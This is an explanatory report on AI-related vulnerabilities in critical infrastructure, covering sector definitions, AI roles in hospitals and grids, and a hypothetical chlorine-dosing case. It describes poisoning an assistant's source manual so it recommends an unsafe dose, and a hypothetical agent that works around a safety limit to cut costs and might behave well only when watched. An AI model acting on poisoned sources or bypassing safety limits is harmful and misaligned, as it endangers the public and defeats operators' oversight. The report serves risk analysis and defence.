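# AI-related vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and their place on the international agenda

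## What critical infrastructure is and where AI is used in it

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems and services whose loss would seriously harm a country's safety, health, economy or government. Common examples are electricity grids, waterworks, hospitals, telephone networks and payment systems. The companies and public bodies that run them have relied on computers for decades and have recently adopted newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI), from models that predict equipment faults to systems that draft text and carry out office tasks. Attackers can use the same technology. Both developments have put critical infrastructure on the agenda of international meetings on AI, where it competes for attention with concerns about misuse, employment and loss of human control.

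### A definition by consequence

Most legal definitions of critical infrastructure are based on what would happen if it stopped working. In 1998 a US presidential directive covered only systems essential to the "minimum operations of the economy and government", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a broader definition, still in force, that covers systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

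The European Union reaches a similar definition in two steps. Its directive on the resilience of critical entities first defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment, and then defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide such a service. Australia's 2023 national strategy also considers time, including facilities and networks whose destruction, or whose absence "for an extended period", would significantly affect the nation's wellbeing or defence.

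This kind of test is hard to apply because the consequences of a failure depend on what else is connected. In January 2019, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The whole gas distribution system was at risk of collapse, so the governor used the public alert system to ask residents to turn down their thermostats, and car makers temporarily shut down production. Probably few people would have named that station as a vital asset beforehand. The Congressional Research Service notes that early federal surveys of critical assets gave inconsistent results. US policy has since put more weight on keeping whole functions going than on protecting particular sites.

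The operator of a piece of critical infrastructure is the utility, hospital, agency or company that runs it. Many operators are private firms. American policy documents often put the private share at 85 per cent, but nobody has established that figure empirically.

### Three official lists

Governments publish lists of sectors to make the definition usable. The American, European and Australian lists all include energy, water, transport, communications, finance and food. They differ on hospitals, and much more on government.

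| | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sectors | 16 | 11 | 11 |
| Hospitals | Part of the health care and public health sector; operators identify themselves | Part of the health sector, but duties fall only on providers that a member state names as critical | Only hospitals with a general intensive care unit |
| Government services | A sector of its own, covering federal, state, local, tribal and territorial facilities | Central government only; courts, parliaments and central banks fall outside | No sector |
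| Emergency services | A sector of its own | No separate sector | No separate sector |

The American and European lists serve different purposes. The American sectors are mainly a framework for voluntary cooperation between government and industry, so a broad list adds little burden. The government facilities sector alone includes nearly 900,000 properties. European governments had until July 2026 to identify individual critical entities, which then acquire legal duties. They base the choice on factors such as the number of users, the size of the area at risk and whether anyone else could provide the service. The directive sets a minimum, so member states may extend the same protection to regional or municipal offices.

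Australia turns the consequence test into thresholds. Under the Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, a water utility is critical if it serves at least 100,000 connections, and a public transport network is critical if it can handle at least five million passenger journeys a month. A hospital is critical if it has a general intensive care unit, which must, among other things, be able to ventilate a patient for several days and have a doctor immediately available at all times. A small country hospital without such a unit is not covered, regardless of how far away the next hospital is. *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)*, from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, lists eleven sectors, which include higher education and space technology but not government services.

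These lists can still change. Australia proposes to add blood supply, large pathology systems and specialised laboratories, as the law firm White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* (2026) explains, and an independent review advised extending the Act to AI. Consultation has closed, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments* (2026). AI is not a sector in the United States either, and *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises this omission.

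These differences matter when governments negotiate. If an international text refers to "critical infrastructure" without defining it, an American official may think it includes a county benefits office, while an Australian official following the statute would not. Electricity, hospitals and the main public services would pass the consequence test, whichever list they appear on.

### Operational technology

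Infrastructure uses two kinds of computing. Office information technology handles e-mail, records and billing. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or operate physical equipment. In a waterworks, for instance, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and a small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller compares the reading with a target and starts or stops a pump. This happens automatically, but a supervisory system displays the process to an operator in a control room, who can step in.

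Industrial equipment also tends to be older than office computers. A company may replace its laptops every four or five years, but industrial controllers often stay in service for fifteen years or longer, because they are part of plant that lasts for decades and because changing one means testing the process again. According to Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, digital controls have replaced mechanical ones over the past forty years, and internet-style networks have replaced isolated ones over the past thirty (Lee, 2026, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). A single site can easily hold equipment from several of these periods, some of it designed when no outsider could reach it.

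Controllers are also harder to update than office computers, which an office can patch and restart overnight. Restarting a controller may mean stopping a turbine or a treatment line, so operators tend to wait for planned maintenance to install security fixes, leaving known flaws in place until then.

The most important difference is that OT can injure people. Staff can correct a wrong invoice the next day, but they cannot retrieve an overdose of chemicals once it is in the water mains. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. The guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the protection of information, since a system can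 have one without the other.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares AI failures at a bank and a utility. A faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut the power. The comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, whose failures can also spread, but it explains why engineers treat the two settings differently.

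Hospitals combine office systems, such as records and billing, with equipment similar to OT, such as ventilators and infusion pumps. A benefits agency has almost no OT, so an AI error there causes harm through decisions and records.

### Four roles for AI

How much an operator could lose because of an AI system depends largely on what staff allow the system to do. Most current uses fall under forecasting, advising staff, controlling equipment, or acting as an agent in administrative systems. These are ordered from least to most by how much the system does before a person decides anything. The order does not rank danger, because a model inside a controller can do more physical damage in a second than an agent processing insurance claims, despite having far less freedom.

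In industrial settings, the roles also correspond roughly to places in the network. CISA and its partners observe that predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically on the business side, sometimes using data exported from the plant. Their examples include both established and potential uses, so they show where AI could be used but give little indication of how many operators use it.

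In **forecasting**, the model estimates something and people decide what to do about it. A utility may use years of sensor readings to predict which pump will need repair, and a hospital may score inpatients by their risk of getting worse. Of the four roles, the most reliable adoption figures are for these hospital models. Using survey data from the American Hospital Association, the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records system in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Predicting the course of inpatients' illness was the most common use, while use for billing and scheduling grew fastest. Healthcare Dive reports that 86 per cent of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 per cent of independent ones.

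**Advising staff.** Some AI systems produce a recommendation or a draft, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. Software in a control room may suggest a setting to the operator. In hospitals, drafting assistants inside the records system write a first reply to a patient's message for a clinician to review (HIT Consultant, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* summarises a study of 2,174 American hospitals in *JAMA Network Open*. In 2024, 31.5 per cent of them had generative AI, the kind that produces text, in their records system, and another 24.7 per cent planned to have it within a year. HIT Consultant cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which about 30 per cent of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas, but only 2 per cent ran it throughout the organisation.

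Counts of approved AI systems miss a good deal of the advice that staff seek from AI on their own. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of them described unapproved use of public AI tools as common; the other operator had blocked such tools early. Some estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of employees used the tools without approval. All of this use was interactive, with a person in charge, and the researchers found no unapproved AI running safety-critical equipment or acting as an agent. The sample was not designed to be representative, and managers could report only the use they knew about.

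**Controlling equipment.** In this role, the model's output changes a physical process without a person acting on it first. Some modern controllers carry a small, pre-trained model that balances electrical loads or keeps a process in a known safe state. Lee writes that industrial operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. However, Lee does not say how many operators are doing this, and both recommends and sells monitoring. Pendleton and colleagues also describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American grid. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe formal adoption of frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the current limit of capability, as cautious and tightly controlled in this field. Public figures on AI in control are scarce, so it seems safest to treat the role as real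 and growing but of unknown size.

**Acting as an agent.** An AI agent takes actions in software or equipment over many steps, rather than only answering questions. In September 2026 the software company Oracle launched one for hospital nurses. According to Jasmine Pennic's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (2026), it searches patient records by voice, prepares summaries and enters bedside observations in the chart. It is one of the less autonomous agents, since a nurse starts the work by speaking.

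The data on AI agents in health care are weak. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 88 per cent of health care organisations said they were preparing for autonomous agents. That figure measures preparation rather than use, and it comes from Imprivata, which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems. Hospital agents will probably spread first in billing. In a survey reported by HIT Consultant, 37 per cent of health systems used generative AI for billing, though that figure includes simple drafting tools.

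Broader surveys agree that AI use in health care is rising but differ on how common it is. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of American health systems have at least one AI application, up from 59 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is surprisingly low, given that 71 per cent of hospitals already had predictive AI in 2024. The 2026 survey reached only 120 health systems, and some executives may not count a risk score that came with their records software as AI. Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show much lower use, at 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses in early autumn 2026, up from 18.1 per cent in November 2025. Those businesses include many small practices and care providers. Comparable figures are much scarcer for electricity,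 water and government offices, so claims about how far AI has spread there rest mostly on the judgement of people who work in the field.

### Where governments discuss it

Most of the international agenda on AI is made up of work in three settings, the AI summits, the G7 and the United Nations. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each host government shapes the programme and invites other states, companies and researchers. The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders and ministers meet every year under a rotating presidency. The United Nations includes almost every state, and its General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI. These meetings usually produce a declaration or similar political text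 that the participants agree on, normally without legal force. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are also recommendations. A government that endorses one of these texts and then does nothing may face criticism from the others, but it breaks no law. EU member states, by contrast, have to write an EU directive into their own law.

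## Four kinds of AI-related vulnerability

The phrase "AI risks to infrastructure" can refer to four different problems. The first is an attack using AI, such as a criminal using AI to break into a hospital's network. The second is an attack on AI, such as a criminal tampering with an AI system that the hospital relies on. The third is an AI failure, in which a system gives bad advice although nobody has attacked it. The fourth is dependence, in which the hospital relies on a system so heavily that its staff cannot manage during an outage. The remedies differ, so an operator that mistakes one kind for another can easily pay for the wrong defence.

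### One wrong dose, four causes

A hypothetical water plant disinfects its water with a chlorine solution. Staff want two grams of chlorine in every cubic metre, and 400 cubic metres flow through the plant each hour, so they need 800 grams an hour. The solution contains 120 grams per litre, so the dosing pump should deliver about 6.7 litres an hour. An AI assistant looks up the strength of the solution in the plant's manual, takes the flow from a sensor, and calculates and recommends a pump setting, which a technician enters. One afternoon an instrument downstream shows twice the intended chlorine, but the staff cannot tell from that reading alone what went wrong.

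Someone may have changed the manual. If the altered page gives the strength as 60 grams per litre, the assistant recommends 13.3 litres an hour, double the right figure. A better model would not have helped, because the calculation is correct for the strength given. This is an attack on AI, the deliberate manipulation of an AI system that an operator relies on, through its data, inputs, software or suppliers. The recommendation looks well supported because the flow reading is right and the assistant can cite the page it used. Staff would find the evidence in the document, perhaps because a paper copy disagrees with the file or the change log shows an unapproved edit. They need to restore the manual, find out how the attacker got in and check what else has changed. After that, the plant can restrict who may edit the assistant's sources.

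An AI failure is harm from an AI system's own error, or from its operator's misuse of it, with no attacker involved. For example, the data feed might freeze before demand falls from 400 to 200 cubic metres an hour. The assistant would still use the old figure and recommend the usual 6.7 litres, twice what the water needs. The design is at fault because it lets the assistant use a reading without checking its age. Staff could recognise the failure because the overdose appears when demand drops and disappears when demand recovers. The remedy is testing before use, monitoring afterwards, and a rule that blocks any recommendation based on a flow reading more than a few minutes old.

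An intruder could also bypass the assistant. In an attack using AI, the AI helps or replaces the human attacker, and the victim need not use any AI. The intruder might have a language model write a convincing e-mail that tricks an employee into giving up a password, then use the model to work out an unfamiliar controller's commands, and set the pump to 13.3 litres directly. Staff would find a setting that no one on the shift had entered, and perhaps a login at an odd hour. They might never learn that AI played a part, because the controller receives the same command with or without AI. Switching off the assistant would not help, so the plant needs ordinary security: a control network separate from the office, tight limits on remote access, and quick detection.

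In the last version, the assistant has worked perfectly for three years. Then the supplier's service goes down just as demand falls by half. Nobody on the shift has calculated the dose by hand since the assistant was installed, so they leave the pump at its last setting, and the water again gets twice the chlorine it needs. Dependence is the exposure that comes from relying on an AI system that may become unavailable, even if it works well. Nothing unusual would have appeared in the logs before the outage, so only a drill would have exposed the problem. The plant lacks human fallback, the ability of staff to run a service safely when the AI is wrong or unavailable. A one-page procedure beside the pump would help if each shift practised it.

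Some precautions work against several causes. A pump that cannot deliver more than eight litres an hour would prevent the overdoses caused by the false manual and the intruder. It would not help with the frozen data feed or the outage, because in both cases the pump is running at its normal rate. An automatic shut-off connected to the downstream instrument would work in all four cases, unless the intruder could disable that too.

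### The 2024 guidelines and what became of them

Three of the four kinds come from American guidance. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. CISA issued a preliminary list of risk categories that December to help them, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The list covered attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that support infrastructure, and harmful faults in how organisations plan, build or run AI. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, used the same three categories in safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

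The definitions were broad enough that attacks using AI included physical attacks as well as computer intrusions, as SecurityWeek's *CISA rolls out new guidelines to mitigate AI risks* reported. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* reports that operators were to use the categories as they assigned responsibility for AI risk, worked out where and how they used AI, found ways to measure the risks, and then acted on the most important ones. The agencies reported that their sectors had so far adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated.

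The categories described for operators what could go wrong but not how likely it was. GAO examined all 17 assessments that agencies had submitted and found that only one estimated the likelihood of any risk. None combined likelihood and severity into an overall level of risk. Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data, and the department had not asked for likelihood in its template.

The guidelines were voluntary, and the programme around them has largely stalled. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its requirement for yearly assessments. Homeland Security had promised better assessment guidance by 31 March 2025. By February 2026 it had moved the date to 31 March 2027, and GAO still lists its recommendation as open. The department says the government has paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure while it reviews its preparedness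 policy.

The distinctions have lasted better than the programme. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in December 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. A presidential order in the Federal Register (2026) of 5 June concentrates on defence. It requires the creation of a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and aims to give operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

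Other parts of the US government have used different categories. In 2024 the Energy Department listed compromise of the AI supply chain as a separate category, as Dark Reading's *Feds* reported.

| Kind | Homeland Security, 2024 | Energy Department, 2024 | NIST draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using AI | Attacks using AI | Hostile applications of AI | "Thwart" |
| Attack on AI | Attacks targeting AI systems | Adversarial attacks against AI; compromise of the AI supply chain | "Secure" |
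| AI failure | Failures in AI design and implementation | Unintentional failure modes | No separate heading |
| Dependence | No separate heading | No separate heading | No separate heading |

### Why dependence needs its own category

The outage at the water plant fell outside Homeland Security's definition of a design or implementation failure, because the definition required a malfunction or unintended behaviour and the assistant had shown neither. Fallback arrangements appear in the official material, but mostly as a remedy for other problems. GAO notes that one of the 2024 sector assessments recommended redundant or fail-safe systems and a kill switch in case someone compromised an AI system. A plant could follow that advice and still have nobody on the night shift who knew how to set the pump.

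NIST's plans for further guidance come closer. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives, as an example of trustworthy AI, a system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors to take additional measures. The alert only works if the supervisors still know what those measures are.

The strongest reason to treat dependence as a separate category is that it can get worse as an AI system improves. A more accurate and better protected assistant lowers the risk of AI failure and of attacks on AI. But staff have to keep checking an assistant that makes a mistake every week, which keeps them in practice. If it makes one mistake in three years, they have little reason to check, and new employees may never learn the calculation.

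One can object that dependence is a condition rather than a cause. Every outage has its own cause, such as a cut cable, an unpaid bill or an attack, and dependence only determines how much harm follows. Infrastructure also depends on electricity and telephones, and nobody treats that as a special class of electrical vulnerability. The objection is logically right, so incident statistics should not list dependence as a fourth cause, or they could count the same outage twice.

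The category is useful for planning, though. Staff still understand pumping when a pump breaks, but if an assistant has taken over their judgement, they may be unable to make the decisions themselves when it goes down. An operator can also measure dependence before anything goes wrong, by estimating how many hours each shift could run the plant safely without the assistant and then testing the estimate.

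### How far and how fast a fault spreads

Knowing the cause of a fault does not tell an operator how much damage to expect. For this reason, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, criticise the usual division into attacks using AI and attacks on AI. Their August 2026 review, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), argues that the division is relevant but misses how frontier AI changes the way harm arises, spreads and escapes control.

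They searched for academic papers and for government and industry reports, mostly from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records, kept 226 and read them against fifty questions, ten on each of five topics:

- what AI newly enables attackers and defenders to do
- how compromised data, models or software get into an operator's systems
- how failures spread from one system to another
- whether people or machines are really in control during an incident
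- whether the organisation can detect a failure, respond and recover

Their main example resembles the water plant case. A transmission company's AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and supplier advisories, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, which a hurried operator accepts. The label "attack on AI" fits the example up to this point, but Thapa and colleagues also describe the later effects. The action strains neighbouring systems, other software reuses the wrong information, and unclear responsibility between the company and its supplier slows the recovery.

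They contrast physical failures, which they say spread over hours, with failures that pass between automated systems too quickly for people to intervene. The contrast is overstated for electricity, where protective relays have long disconnected faulty lines in a fraction of a second. It fits water better. If the plant's storage tank holds four hours of supply, staff have roughly four hours before overdosed water reaches the first customers. But if forty plants use the same assistant and its supplier sends them all the altered manual, they all start using the wrong figure at once, however large their tanks.

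The review's most practical proposal is to measure the time from the start of a fault until staff confirm that they have contained it, including the time they spend checking the alarm, working out what it means and getting permission to act. At the water plant, an alarm within a minute is little use if permission to close the outlet valve takes five hours. This measure would improve on most AI security research, which measures only how accurately or quickly software detects a problem.

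The review acknowledges that its evidence on spread is thin. It includes 157 sources on new capabilities but only 23 on how failures spread between systems, and it warns that these counts reflect how much has been published on a topic, not how often incidents happen. It also includes safety failures only where they overlap with security, so it covers little about ordinary errors such as the frozen flow reading. It found stronger evidence that AI assists human attackers than that AI compromises infrastructure independently, but frontier models have advanced considerably since its search ended.

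The review treats dependence mainly as a weakness in an organisation's ability to respond, and one of its fifty questions is how reliance on AI affects operators' skills. This placement is reasonable, but it makes dependence easy to overlook when listing threats. The review and the four kinds work best together, because an operator can use the kinds to decide what to fix and the review's five topics to judge how urgent the repair is and where to limit the damage.

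### Cases that fit more than one kind

Unapproved use of AI tools by staff is the hardest common case. In interviews, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found such use at nearly every operator they covered, but no malicious intent and no major incident. Employees had nevertheless put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into public chatbots. At one operator, data-leak monitoring software recorded more than 1,300 events in a month.

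Staff use of a chatbot can create different kinds of vulnerability, depending on what happens next. A technician at a water plant might ask a chatbot on her phone how strong the chlorine solution is. If she acts on a wrong answer, the result is an AI failure that is awkward to investigate because the plant has no record of the conversation. If her shift comes to rely on the chatbot, the plant depends on a service that its managers may not know about. If she uploads a diagram of the control network and an intruder later obtains it, the result is a leak that involves no error by the AI and no manipulation of it. The leak could be classed as "misuse by the operator" only by stretching the term, and testing the chatbot would not have prevented it.

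Thapa and colleagues list unapproved use of AI tools as one way an organisation can be compromised, and compare it to an insider threat. All five also worked on the interview study, so the two papers do not independently support that view. It seems better to classify the harm itself and treat unapproved use as a route to several kinds of harm. Many interviewees expected that blocking the tools would lead staff to use their own phones, so many operators offered an approved tool instead. This reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

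Approved software can cause a similar problem. Some interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features without warning, and one said that vendors "change the model whenever they want". A faulty update is an attack on AI if an attacker corrupted it and an AI failure if the supplier was careless, but staff may be unable to tell which at first. Restoring the previous version is sensible in both cases, but only an attack calls for a search for other tampering. The Energy Department lists the supply chain under a separate heading, which makes sense because operators cannot inspect most of what suppliers do and have to rely on contracts and proof of origin.

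An attacker can also make an AI service unavailable without altering anything in it. The Department of Homeland Security counted such interruptions as attacks on AI, according to IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*. That correctly identifies the cause, but whether customers notice depends on how much the plant relies on the service. A single attack can also fit two labels, for instance when an intruder uses a language model to write the false page in the manual. In such cases, an incident report should record both labels.

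A more serious dispute concerns AI agents that cause harm on their own. Suppose the water plant lets an agent adjust the pump, and the agent works around a safety limit to meet a target for chemical costs. No outsider is involved, so under the four-part scheme this is an AI failure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment, roughly pursuing goals that the people in charge did not intend, from what they call "pure malfunctions". They say both could trigger a loss of human control, but do not estimate how likely either is.

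The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Engineers can often find a frozen data feed by testing, because the fault stays the same during the test. A capable agent with the wrong goal might behave well while people are watching. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, which is also how security teams limit the damage from a dishonest employee. The plant would have to guard against its own agent much as it guards against an intruder, even though it would record an incident as an AI failure.

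## Electric power: forecasting, control and the load of data centres

A power grid stores very little of the energy it delivers, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The grid operator forecasts demand, schedules power plants to meet it, holds some capacity in reserve and corrects the remaining difference in real time. AI plays some part in each of these stages, or may soon, and the damage a wrong output does depends on the stage. Data centres, including those that run AI, put a separate strain on the grid.

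### Where AI enters the running of a grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand and some 1,250 generating units, has given one of the more detailed public accounts of a grid operator's use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the uses already in operation separately from those ERCOT is only considering.

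Forecasting is the most established use of AI in electric power. Operators estimate demand for the coming hours and days from the weather, the calendar and past consumption, and they also estimate how much power wind and solar farms will produce. ERCOT uses machine learning to predict how much energy Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, will draw. The tools update their forecasts every hour and cover up to a week ahead. Each forecast averages seven models, most of them variations on decision trees, and a separate neural network helps in some extreme weather. A wrong forecast does harm only when someone uses it to schedule power plants. But forecasting models have the fewest past examples to learn from for extreme weather, which is also when the grid has the least spare capacity.

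A large steam plant can take many hours to start, so the operator uses a demand forecast to decide a day ahead which plants will run. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for plants that weren't needed. If it is too low, the operator has to make up the shortfall with plants that start faster but cost more.

The schedule must also keep the grid stable if any single line or plant fails. ERCOT says the calculations that check this are slow enough to limit what staff can study in real time, and it sees machine learning as a possible way to speed them up. A wrong output could cause operators to miss a line that would overload after the next failure. The grid might run normally for weeks before such a failure made the mistake matter. One sensible precaution would be to have the model choose which cases to study and conventional software do the calculations.

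Reserves are plants, batteries or customers that can raise supply or cut demand at short notice. ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs once a year and acknowledges that the result can be too low. A model that predicted the need closer to the day might do better, but it could also repeat the demand forecast's mistake. If both models use the same weather data and a cold front is missing from that data, the operator will expect too little demand and hold too little reserve to cover the error.

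Dispatch software sets each plant's output target every few minutes, while automatic controls handle changes within seconds. Mistakes take effect almost immediately but may go unnoticed. When ERCOT investigated odd prices in its real-time market, it found that most came from bad data entering the dispatch software. The rules it used to catch such data were slow and error-prone, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner.

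AI can also control equipment directly. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from the energy regulator for Great Britain, gives battery storage as an example. It warns that poorly implemented automation could damage equipment or shut it down at the wrong moment, possibly setting off further shutdowns. The risk grows with the amount of equipment controlled by the same software. A faulty command to one five-kilowatt household battery would have no noticeable effect on the grid, but the same command to 200,000 of them would change the balance of supply and demand by 1,000 megawatts (MW), the output of a large power station.

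Large language models have a more speculative role. In an August 2025 paper, ERCOT suggested that they could advise control-room staff in an emergency, for instance on when to disconnect customers. It also said that their probabilistic output limits their reliability in critical applications and that they are poorly adapted to physical principles. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an operator with two minutes to act still has little chance of checking a plausible recommendation, however good the model usually is.

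ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI. Its data are scattered and often incomplete, few of its staff have trained in machine learning, and security standards make cloud computing difficult to use. These obstacles probably limit how much damage an AI error could currently do there.

### A forecast that is 3 per cent too low

Suppose an operator forecasts evening demand of 40,000 MW, schedules exactly that much generation and holds another 1,000 MW in reserve. If demand is 3 per cent, or 1,200 MW, higher than forecast, the operator uses the whole reserve and is still 200 MW short.

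The operator would first try to import power, pay large customers to use less, or start any plant that can run within minutes. If these measures failed, it would have to disconnect customers, normally rotating the cuts so that no area was without power for long. At two kilowatts per home, 200 MW is the demand of 100,000 homes. If the operator did nothing, grid frequency would fall until automatic relays disconnected customers anyway.

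The operator is short 200 MW and has no reserve left, so if a 900 MW plant broke down in the same hour, the shortage would grow to 1,100 MW. Operators hold reserves largely for breakdowns of this kind, and a bad forecast uses them up beforehand.

A day-ahead error of 3 per cent would often cause no blackout, because operators update their forecasts through the day. By mid-afternoon they could probably see demand running high and start another plant. An error is dangerous when it lasts until it is too late to correct. A model might keep making such an error because demand has changed in a way that its training data do not show, for example after several data centres have opened in the area.

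### Why a shared error is worse

A neighbouring grid can often cover the missing 200 MW. If it also has 1,000 MW of reserve and its own forecast was right, it can send the power and keep 800 MW, provided the lines between the two grids have room. But if the neighbour uses the same forecasting model and its forecast contains the same error, each grid is 1,200 MW short before it uses its reserve. Together they need 2,400 MW and have 2,000 MW of reserve, so they remain 400 MW short and neither can cover the other's shortfall.

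A simple probability calculation shows how much protection the two grids have lost. If each grid's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600 MW, about two-thirds of the errors are smaller than 600 MW. Demand will then exceed the forecast by more than the 1,000 MW reserve about 4.8 per cent of the time.

If two such grids pool their reserves and their errors are unrelated, one grid's error often offsets the other's. The standard deviation of the combined error is 600 MW times the square root of two, or about 850 MW, while the pooled reserve doubles to 2,000 MW. The chance of a shortage falls to about 0.9 per cent. If both grids always make the same error, the standard deviation doubles along with the reserve, and pooling does not reduce the chance of a shortage.

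| Grids pooling their reserves | Chance of a shortage, unrelated errors | Chance of a shortage, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Two | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Four | 0.04% | 4.8% |

Real grids fall between the two columns. Neighbouring grids already share weather, so a heatwave that surprises one forecaster often surprises the next, with or without AI. Extreme errors are also more common than a bell curve implies. A shared model would push the grids further towards the right-hand column. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, in which a component shared by several otherwise independent organisations exposes them all at once.

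Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, reduces the errors specific to each one, but it helps much less with errors in the weather data or demand records they all use. Ofgem suggests monitoring an AI system with something independent of it, such as a different kind of AI, a simulation or a conventional system. In the example, even a crude second forecast would have helped if it had differed from the first in time for someone to start another plant.

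### What energy authorities warn about

The US Energy Department's assessment dates from 2024. The requirement to repeat it ended with Executive Order 14110, so more recent official views have to come from other sources.

Ofgem published the first edition of its AI guidance in May 2025 and the second a year later. It says the sector had by then moved from early pilots to increasing operational use. Ofgem warns that using AI in decisions about interconnected infrastructure could lead to power outages if companies manage it badly. It also warns of slower problems: a model's accuracy can drift as the grid changes, staff may lose skills once AI takes over a task, and they may trust the system too much or too little.

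Ofgem assumes in its advice that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system. It may also be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is. Ofgem therefore advises companies to rely on the equipment and people around the AI to keep the whole system safe. For physical equipment, this could mean a conventional safety system that overrides the AI. Ofgem also recommends human oversight, which is harder to reconcile with its warning about lost skills.

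The guidance describes good practice and, unlike the EU AI Act, creates no new legal duties. Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for AI but says it may change its approach. Companies can also test a real or hypothetical use of AI against the guidance with a panel of experts, as part of a regular exercise. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which covers the July round, states that taking part is not regulatory approval.

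Lucy Yu, the British government's AI champion for clean energy, has been reviewing the same field. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) drew on more than 80 survey responses and 40 expert interviews, a much broader base than one operator's account. Her full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, followed in September 2026 and recommends deploying proven AI faster and establishing clear governance for systems that act with increasing autonomy.

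No public investigation has traced a major blackout to an AI error. Ofgem writes only that AI could cause outages, and the utility failures described in Pendleton et al. and Thapa et al. are hypothetical. These warnings rest on engineering judgement, and there are too few known incidents to estimate how often such failures would happen.

Ordinary software, however, has contributed to a blackout. In August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the staff noticing, and they did not realise that their grid was becoming unstable. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The case shows that wrong or missing information in a control room can have very large effects, but it is not evidence that AI makes such failures more likely. A good AI system might have detected that the alarm software had stopped working.

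The clean record is only modestly reassuring, because in most documented uses AI forecasts or advises, and reserves absorb many of its mistakes before customers notice. An AI error could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Ofgem points out that a faulty output from an opaque model can look like a normal one unless someone checks it separately.

### Data centres as a strain on the grid

The strain from data centres is a different problem, because it would exist even if no grid operator used AI. It can occur without an attacker and while the data centres' computers are working perfectly. Pendleton and colleagues observe that the dependence is mutual, since AI also needs power from the grid.

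Data-centre load is also only partly an AI problem. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada, groups AI training with cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres as "computational load". Public accounts of the main incidents do not show how much of the load came from AI.

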